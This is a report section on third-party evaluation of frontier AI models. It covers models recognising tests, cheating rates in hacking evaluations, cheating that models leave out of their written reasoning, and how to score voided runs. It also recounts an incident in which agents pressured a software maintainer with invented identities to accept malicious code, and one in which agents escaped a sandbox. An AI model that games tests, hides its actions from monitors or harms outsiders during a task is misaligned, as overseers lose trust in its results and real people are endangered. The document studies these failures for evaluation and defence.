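For an outside evaluator, the larger difficulty is getting the conversations. The health-chatbot regulator has none of the millions that the provider holds. It could ask its sixty volunteers to donate theirs, but they might not include anyone with the early signs of a heart attack. A rebuilt conversation also ends after one new reply, so it can't test whether the chatbot would go on to ask about the patient's left arm.

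### Looking for recognition inside the model

A model's activations might reveal that it has recognised a test even if it doesn't say so. Classifiers trained on activations can distinguish test questions from real chats quite well. But their training labels record where each prompt came from, not whether the model thought it was a test. A model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a real user's odd question for a test.

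To get a label for when a model believes it is being tested, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that write the section sign, §, in their answers whenever they believe this. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but to stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

When told that it belonged to this family, the model put the sign in 99.7% of its answers to exam questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge benchmark. It did so in 5.0% of its answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and in 14.8% of its replies to real users. When it was also told that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The sign therefore seems to track something like a belief about being tested, which exam-style questions trigger far more often than harmful requests do.

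The researchers then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. They used ten simple classifiers, 22 measures from a method that translates activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None did consistently better than chance.

The detectors may have failed partly because the researchers built them on the original Qwen model, and the additional training may have changed how the model represents a test. But evaluators face a similar problem whenever a provider updates its model, and the clues in this experiment were conspicuous. For now, a white-box check that finds nothing should provide little reassurance.

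White-box access also lets an evaluator suppress a model's recognition of a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who had trained a model to write code differently when it recognised an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment reduced this behaviour. The method is promising where researchers have planted the behaviour themselves. With an ordinary model, an evaluator would have to rule out a problem that Feng and colleagues found, in which the intervention directly weakens refusals and so makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

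### The assessment that Apollo declined to give

In early 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered the results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports this, citing page 118 of the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published the card and released the model in February.

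Apollo's decision was like voiding a test result, though nobody had cheated. It was sound if the alternative was to publish a favourable verdict that the evidence couldn't support, but it left the public with less information about a model already in use.

The case also illustrates how much awareness depends on the test. The AI Security Institute recorded unprompted mentions of being tested in only 2.3% of its interactions with Opus 4.6, while Apollo saw so many that it gave up on an assessment. Evaluators therefore have to measure awareness in their own scenarios and cannot rely on a low rate from someone else's tests.

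A general rule against assessing models that often mention tests would encourage providers to train their models to stop mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained a Qwen model this way. On one set of trick requests, the original model remarked that it was being evaluated in 29.5% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 0.5%. The rule would have excluded the original model even though it was the more transparent one, while the retrained model still put its secret sign in about a fifth of its answers.

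Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed on its *Scheming research* page in July 2026, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. METR (2026) tested the same model and saw a good deal of reasoning about the evaluation environment. It warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that only deep access to a company's internal systems could settle this.

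### When the case itself informs the model

Some tests are hard to disguise. Multiple-choice questions are simple to score but look like an exam. An incentive to misbehave may be essential to a test and also its most suspicious feature. A simulated website protects outsiders but may not behave like the real one. Even if the test is kept completely secret from the company, the model can still recognise it from these features.

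A message about indigestion after lunch has none of these features, so the health-chatbot regulator should have a better chance of running a test unrecognised than someone testing for sandbagging. But this hasn't been measured, because none of the experiments above asked a frontier chatbot to tell covert medical scripts from real patients' messages about the same complaints.

The regulator could do this itself after the test by mixing its sixty scripts with sixty donated conversations about similar symptoms and asking the chatbot which are tests. With samples of this size, chance can move the AUROC by about 0.1 in either direction. A result near 0.5 would suggest that the scripts are hard to recognise, provided the chatbot answers honestly. If the result were 0.9, the regulator should rewrite the scripts before the next round.

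The first round would still have some value if the chatbot recognised the test, because recognition affects passes and failures differently. If a chatbot recognises a triage test and still recommends an antacid for a possible heart attack, it will probably do no better with a real patient. A failure in a simulated hacking task is harder to interpret, because the model may have misbehaved in the belief that nothing was real. But if a chatbot recognised all sixty scripts and handled them correctly, the results would show that it knows the right advice without showing that it gives that advice to patients.

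## What third-party evaluations of frontier models have recorded

Public institutes and non-profits regularly test frontier models and publish what goes wrong. The provider usually supplies the model and knows about the evaluation, so only the model may be unaware of it. These evaluations therefore can't show whether a covert tester would get the same product as everyone else. They are better evidence of whether four other conditions hold: the scoring is sound, time limits don't distort the result, someone can detect gaming, and the simulated cases harm nobody.

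### How often models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill by hiding a string of characters in a simulated computer network and asking a model to find it. The model has to break into systems to succeed, but each task limits what it may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often models broke those limits to find the string. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

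All five models tried it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably not due to chance, but the gaps between the three OpenAI models could be.

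AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and its cheating, and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters more. CAISI's *Background*, the introduction to a 2025 review by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cites an experiment with a different result. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, and the more capable models generally cheated more. Both results could be right. An able model has less need to cheat on a solvable task, but it is better at finding a way to cheat when a task is impossible and cheating is the only way to pass.

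The ranking of models by cheating also depends on the test, so one evaluator's cheating rate is a poor predictor of another's. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness, but GPT-5.4 cheated at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests. METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

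### Finding the forbidden step

AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each run's full record of reasoning and actions and flag cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand.

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. They are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cheating runs than it wrongly flags honest ones. Suppose it catches 80% of cheating runs. If it flags no honest runs, GPT-5.4's measured rate of 14.1% implies a true rate of 17.6%. If it also flags 5% of honest runs, the true rate is 12.1%, below the measured rate.

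Asking a model afterwards whether it broke the rules doesn't work well, and a denial is weak evidence that it followed them. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

Written reasoning is not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it decides how much to write for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI also saw models consider whether a step would be cheating and then take it anyway.

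CAISI searched the records of its older evaluations in a similar way, and people confirmed each successful case. CAISI found few of them on two of the three benchmarks below:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | GPT-5 found an answer online three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 498 | o3 looked up the later repair twice; o4-mini satisfied the checks without a proper repair five times |
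| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | 15 | At least five models produced the required effect without using the intended flaw |

Failed attempts were much more common. All fourteen models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. AISI's percentages count attempts, so they don't conflict with CAISI's finding that successful cheating was mostly rare.

Whether a guess counts as cheating depends on what the definition is used for. CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of how the model interpreted the rules. That makes sense for deciding whether to void a run, because a lucky guess inflates the score either way. It would be a poor basis for excluding a provider, which could fairly object that nobody had told its model not to guess.

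Reading a sample of the transcripts is not enough to catch rare cheating. A random sample of 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had about a 41% chance of including any of its five cheating runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends that language models read every transcript and people check what the models flag. It suggests starting with broad criteria, such as flagging every web search, and then narrowing them. CAISI's reviewer models became more reliable when given the intended solution, the outcome of the run, and examples of what should and should not count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewer models and has used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

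AISI's staff also read transcripts before publishing any estimate of a model's abilities. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated a published result, but this assurance covers only the kinds of cheating that its monitor and staff can recognise.

### Counting a run that the evaluator has voided

Once an evaluator has found cheating, it has to decide what the run is worth. METR gives a model six runs at each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Suppose that on one task a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate could then be any of these:

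| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Discard | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Count as successes | 5 of 6 | 83% |

Counting faked solutions as failures measures how often the model delivers a legitimate solution when given this task. An employer who can't use a faked solution would want that figure.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is an attempt to estimate how often it succeeds when it keeps to the rules. The estimate is reliable only if, without cheating, the model would have succeeded about as often in those runs as in the rest. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and overstates its success rate.

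Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures understates its ability if it could have solved those tasks honestly. Nobody knows how the three runs would have ended without cheating, so the model's honest success rate could have been anything from 2 in 6, the rate if cheating counts as failure, to 5 in 6, the rate if it counts as success.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon roughly halved when METR removed the illegitimate successes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment changed the estimate by a factor of more than twenty:

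| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. When the model still succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks with usable data, the crossing point lies beyond those tasks, and small changes can move it substantially.

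Small changes in a model's success rate on long tasks can greatly change the estimated task length at which it would succeed half the time. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of four-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at 16 hours. If the model completed 80% of the four-hour tasks instead, the curve would cross at 43 hours, and at 85% it would cross at about 720 hours.

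After METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have constrained the curve. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

The choice can also change which model ranks higher. METR had estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is above GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure of 11.3 hours but well below its higher figure of 71 hours.

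CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and counting them as failures when they are common. If a model succeeds honestly in 60 of 100 runs and cheats in one, discarding that run gives a success rate of 60.6% and counting it as a failure gives 60%, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a model that cheats often, like GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator should define "common" before seeing the results, or it could choose the method that gives the more convenient score.

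In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so counting cheating as failure makes a model that cheats on the hardest tasks look less capable and therefore safer. The result resembles sandbagging, even if the model was trying to score as high as possible.

METR did not rely on the low figure when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It cited OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI abilities instead. That judgment is reasonable but weaker than a measurement, because the benchmark results came from the company being evaluated, and extrapolating a trend can't show whether a model departs from it.

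### Why METR did not disqualify the model

METR's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how often the model cheated and how much its score depended on how cheating was treated. These were the evaluation's most important findings, and readers would not have learned them if METR had refused to publish any result.

Disqualification suits a contest better than a safety evaluation. Removing a cheater from a leaderboard protects the other entrants and denies the cheater a prize. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, the provider may prefer to have no score. If the model's cheating led to disqualification, the provider could avoid an unwelcome result without having done anything wrong itself.

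The better penalty is to void the runs in which a model cheated and publish the cheating. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on that decision. CAISI notes that counting such runs as successes penalises models that keep more closely to the intended task.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see. OpenAI had found and shared other incidents in which the model misbehaved or concealed what it had done, so METR expects that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. This inference is reasonable for a model that cheats clumsily, but weaker for one that hides its cheating well.

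### Limits on time, tokens and attempts

An evaluator can limit how long a model works, how much it reads and writes, or how often it tries. These are different tests.

| Limit | What it caps | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Minutes or hours that pass | Slow or busy servers |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Some models use more tokens for the same work, or pay a different price for them |
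| Attempts | Number of tries at a task | Many tries can turn a rare success into a likely one |

METR doesn't report how long AI agents take to complete a task, because the time depends so heavily on the harness and the company running the model. It limits both tokens and time in each run, and checks afterwards whether the token limit was high enough. In one set of hacking tests, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on easier tasks and up to 50 million on harder ones, so the success rates for the two groups reflect different token limits as well as different difficulty.

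The token budget can matter as much as the choice of model. In the AISI hacking test, ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so the score at the smaller budget did not measure the most the models could do.

An evaluator can check whether a budget limit is holding a model back by repeating some tasks with twice the budget. If the success rate stays the same, the limit probably isn't the problem. If the success rate rises, the evaluator should publish the result as a lower bound, together with the budget.

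More tokens help only if the harness lets the model use them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness summarized the earlier work as the record grew. An evaluator that didn't do this could have underestimated the model's ability even with a high token limit.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $50, a success costs $1,000 on average. A criminal gang might be willing to pay that, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice once has only a 5% chance of success.

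The right time limit for a test depends on how long the model's users could wait in practice. Patients won't wait ten minutes for a reply, so a triage test with a one-minute limit measures something they care about. An attacker can wait all week, so a one-minute limit in a hacking test would mostly measure speed. But OpenAI warns that a test of a model's safeguards may overstate the danger if the testers have far more resources than any plausible attacker.

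Evaluators need time too. METR's runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and several people review the suspicious runs. AISI worries that pressure to keep up with faster releases will make this checking difficult. The health-chatbot regulator can finish its conversations in 72 hours, but it shouldn't promise a verdict by then.

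### When the test case is faulty

A model can also fail because the test is wrong. In SWE-bench Pro, a model has to reproduce changes that programmers made to real software. It passes if its code satisfies a set of automatic checks, some of which it never sees. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but withdrew that advice after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

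An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review of each flagged task, five software engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers did not look at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those are also broken, the broken share of all tasks, by the engineers' count, rises from 34% to 37%.

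OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups, which affect scores in different ways:

| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Checks demand details that the instructions never mention | Correct solutions fail |
| Instructions leave out a requirement | Reasonable solutions fail |
| Instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Models that follow them fail |
| Checks cover too little of the task | Incomplete solutions pass |

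The pass rate of frontier models on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks, because only 70% are sound. Weak checks could explain most of those ten points, since they were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of all tasks. Models may have passed other broken tasks by guessing the missing requirement or by knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

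Faulty tasks can therefore reward cheating. If all the faulty tasks rejected correct work, a model that solved every sound task honestly would score 70%, while one that looked up the expected answers could score 100%.

They can also lead to false accusations. An evaluator who sees a model satisfy a requirement that the instructions never mentioned may suspect that it found the answer, when it simply guessed well. A reviewer who compares every success with the intended solution may flag a legitimate alternative. Unclear rules make such mistakes more likely. CAISI had told models in CVE-Bench not to look up more details of a security flaw, but considered it reasonable for them to download and inspect the affected software. A model that inspected the software was working as a human expert would, but had arguably broken the rule.

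CAISI rewrote the instructions to permit the download, forbid outside analyses of the flaw, and warn that causing the required effect in another way would count as failure. With clearer rules like these, its reviewer models raised fewer false alarms.

An evaluator should therefore check that an honest solver could have passed the case before disqualifying anyone. Voiding a run because the task was faulty is not a penalty, so the record should distinguish such runs from those voided for cheating.

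A faulty task does not excuse everything a model does in response. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that no model could solve it. One model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually used a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Because of the misconfiguration, the run couldn't be used to judge whether the model could solve the task, but it showed a good deal about what the model would try when it failed.

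### Nineteen actions outside the test

A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them access to the live internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

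In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages overstate the evidence because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to this connected line of activity. An evaluator that repeats a case needs to prevent each run from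 finding traces of earlier ones, or the case is no longer fresh.

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with proper instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive or target outsiders, because AISI had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

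The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not notice until the 28th, when they saw unusual data leaving the system. They then stopped all the runs within an hour. They relied on general network monitoring to detect the problem because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself.

### Would clearer instructions have prevented it?

AISI later replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet, and published the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Its researchers restarted the model from a summary of its work so far and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 responded, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all sixteen pieces.

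The researchers then added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, but it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. A clear prohibition evidently helps a great deal, but an evaluator can't rely on it to protect outsiders.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that AISI tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The size of the gap supports AISI's view that training matters and makes it harder to attribute the attacks entirely to the test.

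Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI's investigation gives some reason for caution, citing Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The two claims concern different incidents and perhaps different monitors, so both may be true. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

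The earlier incidents at Anthropic had a simpler cause. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. If the model believed this statement, that would partly excuse it for treating a real company as part of the exercise. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose, and Mythos 5 invented its own reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated.

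### Realism against containment

Models can damage more real things in tests that more closely resemble real work. Evaluators have three main ways to handle internet access, each with a drawback.

| Internet access | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The model can work as a real user or attacker would | It can harm outsiders or look up the answer |
| Approved sites only | It can still install the tools it needs | It may miss a legitimate route, and a blocked site may reveal the test |
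| Simulated | It can't reach anyone outside | It may notice that the sites are not real |

Models can get inflated scores by looking up answers. CAISI cites the evaluator Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and, in hacking tests, limits models' access to software packages and a list of approved sites.

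When AISI replayed the July incident, it left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because the model recognised the simulation too often for AISI to trust the conclusions. Improving the simulator may help, but AISI will have to keep improving it as models get better at noticing flaws.

AISI advises evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was simulated, and that belief can't excuse the model's behaviour if it holds it about real targets too.

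AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October AISI could resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and changes to how it designs the tests.

Monitoring alone would not be enough. If a monitor blocks 99% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 19 attempts gets through is 17%. If it blocks 90%, the chance is 86%. The environment therefore has to limit what a model can reach, and AISI (2026) now holds that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends restricting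 the model's permissions, giving it passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

The health-chatbot regulator avoids most of this conflict as long as the chatbot only writes replies. If the provider lets it call an ambulance, an invented heart attack could send a real crew to an empty address. The provider could block the call only if it knew which accounts belonged to the regulator, and then the test would no longer be secret. The regulator could instead warn the ambulance service, much as the Houston laboratory tells a police officer about the false case submitted in his name. The dispatcher would recognise the address and send nobody, while the call would look ordinary to the provider and the chatbot.

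## What law and access agreements let an outside evaluator do

The health-chatbot regulator can keep its test secret from the provider because anyone can open an account. An unreleased model, or one that a company uses only internally, runs on computers the company controls, so an evaluator has to ask for access. This difference affects each of the main ways to test:

| Who tests, and what | Can the provider be unaware? | What may follow |
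|---|---|---|
| A private evaluator tests a public product | Yes | The evaluator can publish but not punish, and the provider may close its accounts |
| An EU market surveillance authority tests a product on the EU market | Yes, the authority may use a cover identity | Orders to correct or withdraw the product, and fines |
| The European Commission requests access to a general-purpose model | No | Fines, including for refusing access |
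| An invited evaluator tests an unreleased model | No | Whatever the contract allows |

### Testing under a cover identity in Europe

Regulation 2019/1020 sets out how EU countries check that products on sale are safe and legal. Article 14 requires each country to give the public bodies that do the checking, called market surveillance authorities, the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and the power to acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act applies the regulation to AI systems and lets authorities use both powers remotely.

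An AI system here means a product such as a chatbot, not the general-purpose model underneath it. Permission to acquire samples remotely would make little sense for AI systems if it covered only physical goods, so a conversation with the product arguably counts as a sample, though a provider might dispute this.

If the health-chatbot regulator were such an authority, it could therefore probably run its test much as the example describes. To act on the result, it would also have to show that the provider had breached a duty. The Act counts emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but a chatbot that offers only general wellness advice might not qualify as high-risk. The authority can keep the test secret while it runs, but it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before ordering a withdrawal, so the company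 would learn of the test before then.

For high-risk systems, authorities can also demand documentation and training data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A university group or non-profit has none of these powers when it acts on its own.

### When the Commission needs the model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models when a provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

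A request for access must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline, so the provider knows about the evaluation before it begins. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also test some products covertly. Article 75 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office could test ChatGPT under a cover identity and, if the answers were worrying, request access to the model to find out why. It would have more difficulty with a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market.

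### American audits and pledges

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, a schedule that companies can prepare for.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord does not specify how the outside reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A company could therefore keep its pledge and still choose the evaluator, the date and the subject of the review.

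Mandatory reporting rules can also leave gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. That law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The outside researchers who investigated the break-in therefore depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

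### Terms of service and safe harbours

A private evaluator who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service, which commonly require accurate registration details and forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Giving a false name or age can therefore breach the contract even if the conversation is harmless.

If an evaluator breaches a provider's terms, the most likely consequence is that the provider closes the account, which ends the test. Criminal charges are much less likely. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to create fake accounts to study discrimination, a US federal court concluded that merely breaching a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. A provider could still sue an evaluator for breach of contract.

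In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended that both governments and developers adopt safe harbours. Their version would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", which could arise if a safe harbour shielded evaluators from claims by outsiders, such as the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted during AISI's tests. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter that still asked for protection from retaliation, Reuters reports.

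A safe harbour that required researchers to register their accounts with the provider could defeat covert testing. Researchers could instead register with an independent body that reveals the accounts to the provider only after the test.

### What an invited evaluator signs

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs an agreement with the provider. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

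One excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research results from a publicly available version. So even an evaluator under contract may be freer to report what the public product does than what an unreleased model does. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says that payment never depends on the result. But it chooses them, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform.

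The provider usually influences the date as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, says that developers engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum sees outside tests as a complement to internal ones, because a company's own teams know its systems best and full replication is expensive and may expose trade secrets. These are good reasons to involve the company, but it can be involved without seeing the test cases. The Forum also values assessors who choose their own methods.

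### How deep an audit can go

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because a test of its best-known product can miss a riskier model that staff use internally. They define four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
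| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an API, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models with white-box access, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
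| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole organisation, with tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first audit level was achievable in January 2026. At that level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so they have little protection against a company that wants to game the test. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw a negative conclusion, which penalises secrecy without requiring proof of gaming.

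Auditors can surprise the company again at the deepest level of access, because the company knows they are always present but doesn't know which office or record they will inspect next.

European rules leave the required depth open. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and then define three levels:

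- Black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- Grey-box access, which shows some internals such as word probabilities, with substantial information. This might suit a model with significantly greater abilities.
- White-box access with comprehensive information, which might suit a step change in abilities or a release decision that depends on the result.

A lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as restricted access. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who waits for the public release has more time, but can detect dangerous abilities only after users have them, and the product's safeguards and usage limits may hide what the model can do.

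### What deeper access reveals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo's main reason is that models notice when they are being tested. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. When they removed remarks about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in another condition, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

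These effects are larger than those Knecht and colleagues found in open models, so awareness may matter more in some models than in others. An evaluator with an ordinary account could not have run the experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning while the model is working.

Testing from outside requires no invitation or confidentiality agreement, gives the evaluator the same product that users get, and lets other groups repeat the test. Goyal and colleagues studied how much an auditor can make up for limited access by asking more questions. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries, and how much access they had to the audited model's internals. In the table, AUROC measures how well the auditor separates dishonest answers from honest ones.

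| Task | What helped most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a model's bias between two groups | More queries and a larger auditing network | More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger networks, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect that a provider has substituted the model's answer to a different question | Access to internals | AUROC was about 0.50 with answers alone and averaged about 0.69 with every layer visible |
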